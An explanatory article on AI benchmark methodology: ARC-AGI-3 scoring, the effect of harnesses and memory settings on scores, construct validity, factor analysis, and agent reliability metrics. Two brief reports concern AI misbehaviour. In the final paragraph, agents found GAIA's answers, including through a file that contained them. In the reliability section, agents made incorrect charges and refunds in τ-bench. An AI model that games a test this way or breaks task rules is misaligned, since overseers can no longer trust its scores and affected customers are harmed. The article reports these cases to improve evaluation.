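ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of grids with 135 small games. Of these, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private, shown only to models that ARC Prize tests through the developers' servers. The remaining 55 are private and reserved for ARC Prize's competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to discover both by experimenting and then apply what it has learned in later levels that combine several rules.

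Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. So when ARC Prize says humans solve 100 percent of the games, it means somebody solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

The score depends on action efficiency, meaning how few moves the player needs on first meeting the game. For each level,

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

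where h is the number of actions a typical successful person took and a is the number the model took. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. (The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132 percent, but the paper's explanation and the version of the formula in *Schema* (2026) both set the limit at 115.)

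Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a model finishes the first three of five levels and takes twice as many actions as a person on each. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25/15, or 10 percent. If it had matched the person on those three levels, it would have scored 40 percent.

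To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a model that needs more actions than that would earn at most 4 percent for the level anyway. But the levels come in sequence, so a model stopped on the first level can't attempt the later ones, which count for most of the score.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model reached 1 percent, and with scores so close to zero, the models' order meant little. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was first with 0.37 percent under the original scoring rule, which compared models with the second-best of the ten human players. In the paper's April revision, Claude Opus 4.6 was first with 0.50 percent.

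### Why the models failed in the spring of 2026

Replays of the models' games are more informative than their scores. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff had coding agents compare 160 replays with a written strategy for each game, and a person then checked the findings.

Most often, the models identified what an action did but not its purpose in the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified within six steps that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted its moves. A model could also win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7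 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

The two models also failed in different ways, which can't be seen from their scores alone. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea and then abandon it. For example, in a game with mirrored movement, it identified the mirroring but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

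A model that lost its reasoning after each move would behave much like GPT-5.5, and the harness may have caused that loss. The results therefore do not establish that these models cannot form a theory and keep to it. GPT-5.5's scores and the evidence about its reasoning also come from different set-ups. The scored runs returned no reasoning, so ARC Prize had to study it in a separate mode that asked for fuller descriptions.

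### OpenAI changes two settings

Scores rose quickly over the summer. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Opus 4.8 reached 1.5 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent. A few days later, OpenAI objected that the test had put its model at a disadvantage.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol normally reasons in private messages before it acts, and those messages stay in the conversation. ARC Prize's harness discarded them after every move. The model could see its past actions and the short notes it had written beside them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

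OpenAI ran the public games again with two changes. It kept the model's private reasoning, and instead of dropping old text, it used compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of the conversation. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

The model was the same in both tests, so the difference must come from how OpenAI ran it. The published totals don't show how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI reports scores only with both off or both on. OpenAI also had an interest in the result. The comparison that made the headlines, 38.3 percent for Sol and 30.2 percent for Opus 5, is unfair because Sol's figure comes from a different harness and from the public games, which are easier.

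In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet largely accepts OpenAI's point. He objects to a harness built for the benchmark but considers general settings fair if any customer can use them and the tester reports the settings and the cost.

Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 also calls for some caution, because Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public and could have trained it on similar games without having seen the hidden ones. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics, but worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

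### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model receives all the information it needs to solve the game and writes its own visible notes, which it can read on later moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each developer built for its own model. For Astra, these features preserve private reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

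ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
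| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score. Astra scores 96.7 percent with no reasoning effort, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The higher-scoring runs also cost less. More effort per move can lower the total cost too, probably because the model makes fewer useless moves.

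In the bottom row, the Provider Adapter raises the model's score by more than 61 points, even though a model set to no reasoning should have little private reasoning to keep. Some other feature, perhaps compaction, may therefore account for much of the gain, but we can't tell from the table, which doesn't report either feature on its own. It's also unclear why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no effort than with low effort.

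With maximum effort and the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Its score of nearly 100 percent leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. But Astra's best run cost far more than human testers did, at about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed.

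The most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores come from different harnesses, and that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the same harness as Sol. That is still an eightfold rise over Sol's score within a few months.

### Whether private reasoning belongs to the system

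The Provider Adapter arguably gives the more accurate picture. Human testers also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning and sells them with the same memory features, so a customer who builds a product with Astra can use the system that scored 99.9 percent.

The features also work on games they weren't designed for, since the Provider Adapter helped Astra on 55 games that the public has never seen. Many harnesses don't transfer this way. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize has also released a harness that scores 100 percent on all the public games by replaying human moves, which takes no intelligence.

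The case for the Standard harness is that a general system should be able to manage with visible notes, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should solve the games under those conditions. Astra can write down anything it likes, so if it loses track of a game, it has failed to judge what would matter later. People face the same problem when they hand work to a colleague, and so will AI systems that have to pass tasks to one another. Using the same interface for everyone also makes it possible to compare companies, whereas the private reasoning is hidden even from the tester.

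Which harness to use depends on the claim being tested. A single success under general-purpose settings refutes the claim that models of this kind cannot learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. The Provider Adapter result is such a success, so the limit lay in the set-up. If the claim is that Astra can manage its own memory, the relevant score is the Standard one, and 62.7 percent shows a real weakness. Either harness works for comparing two models, as long as both models use it.

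Neither score shows that Astra is an AGI. ARC Prize does not claim that it is, and said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove this. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect, whereas much of the real world is open-ended. The scores also don't separate the effect of Astra's size from that of its training, so they cannot show what scaling in the narrow sense contributed.

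ARC Prize now reports both harnesses on its leaderboard. It is considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Work on a fourth version of the benchmark had already begun in March, and a fifth was planned, according to TBPN Digest's *arc prize launches arc agi v3 a game based agentic benchmark* (2026).

### How to vary the conditions

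1. Write down everything that could change the score apart from the model: the prompt, the reasoning effort, the limits on tokens and actions, the handling of memory, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Include safety filters. On GDPx, a test of long professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first if one leaves out the three fields in which filters interfered, as Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports.

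2. Check that a perfect solver could pass. Work out how long the shortest complete answer is and compare it with the token limit, and confirm that every puzzle has a solution. Apple's puzzles would have needed both checks.

3. Change one condition at a time, with the same model and the same unseen tasks. Two settings that may affect each other need four runs: neither, each one alone, and both. OpenAI published the first and last of these, which is why nobody outside the company can say which setting mattered more.

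4. Test every model in every harness before comparing models. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, three of the four scores are public. Sol's score with the Provider Adapter is missing, so we don't know how far Astra is ahead when each model can use its own memory features.

5. Separate a better harness from more computation. A harness that lets a model try again also lets it spend more, and the extra attempts might have helped without any clever design. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) deals with this on ARC-AGI-3 by including a version in which the model keeps refining its play but the harness never changes. Only an improvement beyond that version counts in favour of changing the harness.

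6. Report the score, the cost and the harness together, along with the set of tasks. "GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3" leaves out most of what a reader needs. "GPT-6 Astra, at high effort with the Provider Adapter, scores 99.9 percent on the semi-private games for $18,817, and 54.8 percent for $40,705 with the Standard harness" is clumsier, but nobody can mistake it for a fact about the model alone.

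## Infer a capability from many scores

Even an uncontaminated score from a fair harness only shows how a model did on one test. The claim "this model can reason" is much broader, because it also covers problems nobody has written yet. Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence and personality, which they cannot observe directly either. They call such a quantity a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is meant to measure.

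### The evidence that a model can reason

Suppose a model solves 90 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, and its developer says that it can reason.

A test should cover the whole ability it is meant to measure, which psychologists call content validity. Mathematics problems cover only part of reasoning, which also includes planning, drawing conclusions from rules and finding patterns outside mathematics. Coverage can be poor even within mathematics. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AIME competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high AIME score does not show that a model can cope with the awkward numbers in an engineering problem.

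Different tests of the same ability should agree, a property called convergent validity. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested models on a text version of Raven's matrices, a classic reasoning test that asks for the missing entry in a three-by-three grid. When the models chose from eight answers, GPT-5 scored 54 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56. When they had to write the answer themselves, GPT-5 rose to 60.5 percent and Claude fell to 38.5. Claude ran with its reasoning mode off, so the scores are not a fair comparison of the two models. But the puzzles were the same in both formats, and anyone who saw only the multiple-choice scores would have thought the models were about equally good at them.

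Tests of different abilities should agree less than tests of the same ability (discriminant validity). If models' scores on a mathematics test track their geography trivia scores as closely as their scores on other mathematics tests, the test may be measuring general quality, or just model size.

Finally, the score should predict success on new tasks (predictive validity). A tester can set aside several types of reasoning problem, use the existing scores to forecast which models will solve them, and compare the forecast with a simpler one based on model size. This is probably the most useful evidence, since people want to understand a model's reasoning so they can predict what it will do next.

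### How benchmark makers define what they measure

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often benchmark papers provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model cut them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors claimed.

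About 78 percent of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. That leaves about 41 percent of benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. Most of the abilities were composites, such as "agentic capabilities", which combines understanding a request with producing output in the right format. When a model scores low on one of these, the score does not show which part failed.

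Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Around 39 percent took at least some questions from whatever data were easily available, and 81 percent used exact matching for at least part of the score. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure.

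These percentages are rough, because agreement between two reviewers who read the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also relies on what each paper reports, so it can underrate a good benchmark that has a poor write-up. It leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, including many that people now cite for the leading models.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Three concern contamination, reused data and statistics. The other five are to define the ability, measure only that ability, use a representative sample of tasks, study the errors, and justify why the score supports the claim.

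Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K, the set of primary-school word problems. The GSM8K paper calls the set useful for probing reasoning, but the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Accepting an unevaluated expression such as 12 × 7 − 5 as an answer would remove the arithmetic. Rating how much reading and how much logic each problem needs would help separate reading comprehension from reasoning. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of primary-school mathematics, and that the GSM8K paper should have explained how this relates to logical reasoning in general.

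### Putting many tests on one scale

One way to depend less on any single test is to combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) says that it works because benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across different subjects. The index uses a formula from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare people who had sat different exams:

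score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. The slope a determines how sharply the test separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. With a = 1, the formula gives these scores:

| Capability minus difficulty | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |
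| 4 | 98% | 55 to 1 |

One unit of capability moves the score from 50 to 73 percent in the middle of the range, but only from 95 to 98 percent near the top. In both cases, the odds of success grow by a factor of about 2.7. So a gain of 3 points on a nearly solved test can represent as much progress as a gain of 23 points on a harder one.

The formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100 percent. If 16 percent of a test's tasks reject every correct solution, a perfect model scores 84 percent, and the formula places it only 1.7 units above the test's difficulty. Multiple-choice tests need another correction, because a model that guesses among four options will get about 25 percent right.

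The formula can compare models that were never run on the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on test A, so its capability equals A's difficulty, which we can set to 0. A newer model scores 95 percent on A and 50 percent on test B. Its capability is therefore 3, and so is B's difficulty. If the latest model scores 73 percent on B, its capability is 4, even though it was never run on A.

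An error in one rating spreads along the same chain to the others. Suppose the middle model had seen some of test A's answers and would have scored 88 percent without them. Its true capability is then 2, and B's true difficulty is also 2. The leak has raised the latest model's rating from 3 to 4, although that model had seen no leaked answers. Using many overlapping tests reduces this problem, provided the leaks do not all favour the same models.

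### The trend in Epoch's index

On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90 percent faster than before. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the recent rate at 14 points a year.

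The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because the formula predicts the same scores if we add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if we multiply them all by ten and divide the slopes by ten. A model with 150 points is therefore not 20 percent more capable than one with 125. An extra point also doesn't raise test scores by a fixed amount, because its effect depends on the test's difficulty and slope. Points have no known economic value, though Epoch AI hopes it may eventually be possible to relate them to revenue.

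Reasoning models arrived soon after the trend steepened. The index doesn't separate their gains from those of larger models, so it can't show how much of the speed-up came from scaling in the narrow sense.

### One general ability or several

The index assumes that one number per model is enough. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations between many scores.

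In a one-factor model, each test score is the factor times a number called a loading, plus an error specific to that test. If all quantities are in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The analyst works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, and the average share for these three tests is 65 percent. If one factor cannot reproduce the correlations, the analyst adds more factors.

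*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two early attempts to infer capabilities from many scores. One of them, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023), analysed 29 language models and found three correlated factors, which it named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science, which is unsurprising with so few language models.

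Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tried to find the divisions from a theory of human abilities in 591 models, but could not get an acceptable fit. They did get one with a general factor, which explained about 66 percent of the variance, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and subject knowledge.

In a more recent analysis, Haznitrama and colleagues took the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. This suggests that the tenth benchmark in a typical comparison adds little information to the other nine.

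Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports a second, smaller component besides the general factor. It is high for models that do well at tasks requiring many actions with tools but are relatively weak at mathematics and vision. The component is named after Anthropic's Claude models, which fitted this description at the time. It seems to reflect one company's training priorities more than a basic mental ability.

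### Why scores rise together

Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, not because a single ability produces both. Compute could explain correlations between language models' scores in the same way. If more training improves both translation and algebra, the two scores will correlate across models of different sizes even if the skills have nothing else in common.

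Epoch AI similarly suggests that companies may work on each subject separately, for example by buying training data for it, and make sure that every release improves in most of them. Alternatively, some underlying quantity may drive the gains, perhaps the length of text over which a model can keep its reasoning coherent. The correlations alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

Comparing models of the same size would remove part of the effect. Kearns did something similar with 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic problems. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he subtracted the part of each score that parameter count could predict, so size explains only part of the agreement. Some of the remaining correlation may come from the amount and quality of training data, which parameter count does not capture.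 Many models on public leaderboards are also near-copies of one another, which is why Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591.

If the general factor mostly reflects compute, larger models should keep improving on everything that loads on it. If it mostly reflects companies adding data for one subject after another, the gains may not extend to subjects nobody has targeted. Both views predict rising scores on the familiar benchmarks.

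### Weaknesses that a common factor hides

A model that scores 90 percent on nine tests and 0 on a tenth averages 81 percent, so it ranks above a model that scores 80 percent on all ten. That ranking would be a poor guide for a user who needs the tenth skill.

A more serious problem is that factor analysis explains only differences between models, so it can't detect a weakness they all share. If every model scores zero on a test, those scores can't correlate with anything. Adding ARC-AGI-3 to a factor analysis at its launch, when every leading model scored close to zero, would have revealed almost nothing, even though models differed from people more on that test than on any other. A structural limit of transformers would be a shared weakness of this kind, so a strong general factor is not evidence against one.

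An average can also hide weaknesses that only some models have. Haznitrama and colleagues built a benchmark from three tests that psychologists use on people, and its overall score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But the picture version of Raven's matrices alone correlated at only 0.09 with that average, and at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, which also requires finding rules in grids. We would expect this pattern if abstract visual reasoning were a separate ability. However, the 0.87 comes from only six models and has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.99, so the study gives good reason to test for such an ability but not much evidence that it exists.

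### Three attempts at a more detailed profile

Kearns addresses this by building model size into the factor analysis. In his structured capabilities model, size influences several hidden capabilities, which determine the scores along with a separate error for each test. He also converts the scores to a logistic scale like the one in Epoch's index. In a standard factor analysis of his data, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance, while in his model three factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. The first is strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on tracking objects over many steps.

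Kearns's results do not quite support his conclusion that the general factor is a stand-in for size. When he converted the scores but left size out, he got nearly the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the conversion was mainly responsible for breaking up the dominant factor. All three new factors also still correlate with size.

To test prediction, he hid one task at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80 percent of models to forecast how the strongest 20 percent would do on the hidden task. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model and 1.47 for an earlier method that extracts capabilities without allowing for test-specific errors. A forecast from size alone had an error of 3.56. Using other scores is therefore much more accurate than using size alone, but his model's advantage over the earlier method is not statistically significant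 (p = 0.64), and about 70 percent of it comes from a single task.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the questions instead of the correlations. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, to rate what a question requires, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of various subjects. The *ADELE technical blog*, which presents the version published in Nature in 2026, describes this as defining abilities in advance instead of discovering them afterwards.

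A language model rates each question's demand on every scale, following written instructions with examples. A second step plots the tested model's success rate against demand on each scale and turns the curves into a profile of its abilities. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the demand is 4. Unlike a factor, this profile does not depend on which other models were in the sample.

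The scales also separate difficulty from the amount of work. A question that requires ten easy additions to be right is harder to pass than a single addition because each addition is another chance for error. Zhou and colleagues record the extra additions as volume, not as arithmetic that is ten times harder. Another scale rates how unusual a question is, since models may have memorized common ones.

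The study applied the method to 15 models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to write a long chain of thought were better at logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, at understanding people's minds. The separate scores are useful evidence on scaling because a single index would have merged the effects of model size and chain-of-thought training.

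Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict from the demand ratings whether a model would answer a given question correctly. It beat predictors that used the question's text, particularly on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data. Of the three approaches, this one has the best evidence that it can predict performance on unseen tasks. It should still have trouble predicting failures that make no sense in human terms. For example, counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK would rate as very easy on any scale designed for people, yet DeepSeek-V3 failed at it every time.

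*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Ilić and Gignac also used. It scores ten broad abilities from 0 to 10 each, and a total of 100 represents the range of a well-educated adult. GPT-4's total was 27 and GPT-5's was 57. Both scored 0 for storing new long-term memories and 4 for retrieving what they had already learned.

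The total score alone would have hidden this, because it more than doubled between the two models while long-term storage stayed at zero. A model could reach a total of 90 without storing anything. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its other scores are weak evidence about current models. The zero for storage is a better candidate for a structural limit, because it results from developers freezing a model's parameters after training.

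The equal weights are a convention. The profile supports some crude forecasts. For example, a model with no long-term storage will not remember next week what a user taught it today, unless another part of the system keeps a record. But the profile provides no formula for predicting success on a new task.

### Whether models have abilities at all

All three profiles assume that a word like "reasoning" refers to something in a model. Philosophers of psychology disagree about whether a valid test requires this.

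On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning exists in whoever takes the test and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that this is very hard to show for language models. Researchers who study the inside of these models have found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as adding numbers or recalling where a landmark is, but nothing that corresponds to reasoning as a whole. Freiesleben still thinks people can say that a model reasons, because such words help them describe and predict what models do.

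Samuel Messick and Michael Kane proposed a more practical account, in which researchers judge whether the evidence justifies a particular use of a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this account to machine learning. A score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, so a researcher should state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence on each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. In a later paper, Freiesleben accepts much of this but objects that it does not explain what "reasoning" means.

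To infer a capability from many scores, Freiesleben uses the nomological network, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. In their account, a construct gets its meaning from its expected relations to other things. Reasoning, for example, should improve performance on tasks such as continuing a sequence, rise with working memory, and have little to do with emotional intelligence. Researchers should write down this network before they build a benchmark, then check whether the scores follow it. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, partly because people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the researchers intend. Borsboom objects that correlations, however large, don't prove that a test measures anything. Freiesleben replies that if a real cause exists, it should produce the expected correlations, so checking them is at least a necessary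 step.

The proposal is hard to apply to language models in practice. If larger models are better at almost everything, reasoning scores will correlate with emotional intelligence scores too, and every benchmark will fail that part of the check. The comparison would have to use models with similar training compute, and there may not be enough of them.

Expectations based on human performance can also be wrong for models. Haznitrama and colleagues report that models did better on Raven's matrices as text than as pictures, while people in a small trial, with nine per format, solved about 81 percent as pictures but only 43 to 44 percent as text.

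When scores contradict the network, either the test or the theory may be wrong. Freiesleben notes that some studies find models with excellent reasoning and very poor working memory, which should not happen if theories of human cognition apply to them. He would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible, but if researchers always blame the benchmark, no result can count against the theory. It is better to change the test and check whether the contradiction remains.

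Haznitrama and colleagues did this with a working-memory test in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should not reopen an empty one. The models could read the full history of their moves, so they did not have to remember anything. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as pictures, and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description containing no new information. The researchers take this as a sign that models struggle to work with information they already have. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 misread the pictures, which would also lead it to reopen empty boxes. Either way, the evidence supports the claim that GPT-5 loses track of boxes when it has only pictures, but not the broader claim that it has a poor working memory.

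## Measure reliability and length of task, not only average success

Suppose two agents (models that act through tools such as a web browser) both score 80 percent on a test. Agent A has an 80 percent chance of success on each task. Agent B always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth. Running each task once does not distinguish them. Over eight independent runs of each task, A succeeds every time on about 17 percent of the tasks (0.8⁸), while B does so on 80 percent.

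Researchers write pass^k for the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k runs, and pass@k for the share that it solves in at least one. A scores higher than B on pass@8 because A solves nearly every task at least once, while B stays at 80 percent.

Which agent is better depends on the job. If a program can check the result, as it often can in coding, A is more useful because a failed run can be retried. If the agent pays refunds and nobody checks them, B is safer because its operator can find out which requests it gets wrong and send those to a person.

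### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and car safety. They divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these with twelve metrics. The main ones are:

| Dimension | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed | 5 of 5 or 0 of 5 runs: 1. 4 of 5: 0.36. 3 of 5: 0.04 |
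| Robustness to rewording | Accuracy with reworded instructions divided by accuracy with the originals, at most 1 | 72% instead of 80%: 0.9 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure | Failure at 90% confidence: 0.19 |
| Safety | 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times its average severity | Violations on 4% of tasks, severity 0.5: 0.98 |

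Other metrics cover whether an agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources from run to run, and whether it copes with broken tools. Two more measure predictability through calibration (when an agent is 80 percent confident, it succeeds 80 percent of the time) and discrimination (it is more confident on the tasks it gets right). An agent that reports 80 percent confidence on every task can be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help predict which tasks it will fail.

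The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, files and code, and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tool calls fail.

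Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, although incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most agents recovered well from broken tools, but some did much worse when the same request was worded differently. Consistency of outcome improved little, and on GAIA the models got only a little better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones.

### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

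Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80 percent, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The tracker now includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different scales. The most reliable agent on the tracker has an error rate 70 percent lower than the least accurate agent's, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is 58 percent smaller. More accurate agents also tend to be more reliable, with a correlation of about 0.92 between accuracy and overall reliability across the 15 agents.

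The consistency formula also scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 20 to 80 percent, (2p − 1)² remains 0.36, although its chance of five successes in a row rises from 0.03 percent to 33 percent. As expected, an agent in the tracker with 50.3 percent accuracy has the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, while the least accurate agent scores 0.80 because it fails so regularly. The same effect may help explain why small models are often as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that large models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more.

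The Brier score has the opposite bias. An agent that always gives its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.84 if it succeeds 80 percent of the time, though its confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it will fail from the ones it will complete. So the paper's metrics are less independent of accuracy than they are meant to be.

The result depends on the benchmark too. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, and each benchmark was run with only one harness. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026), which has some of the same authors, applied four of the metrics to CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code behind scientific papers. Among five agents, the most accurate was also the most consistent. The agents succeeded in 93 percent of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1 percent, whereas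 agents on τ-bench were badly overconfident. Changing the harness raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on CORE-Bench from 51.3 to 94.9 percent, and a change that large could easily alter its reliability as well.

The first published numbers were also flawed, because the original consistency formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, even four successes in five attempts. Princeton has corrected the formula and blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including access to a file that contained them.

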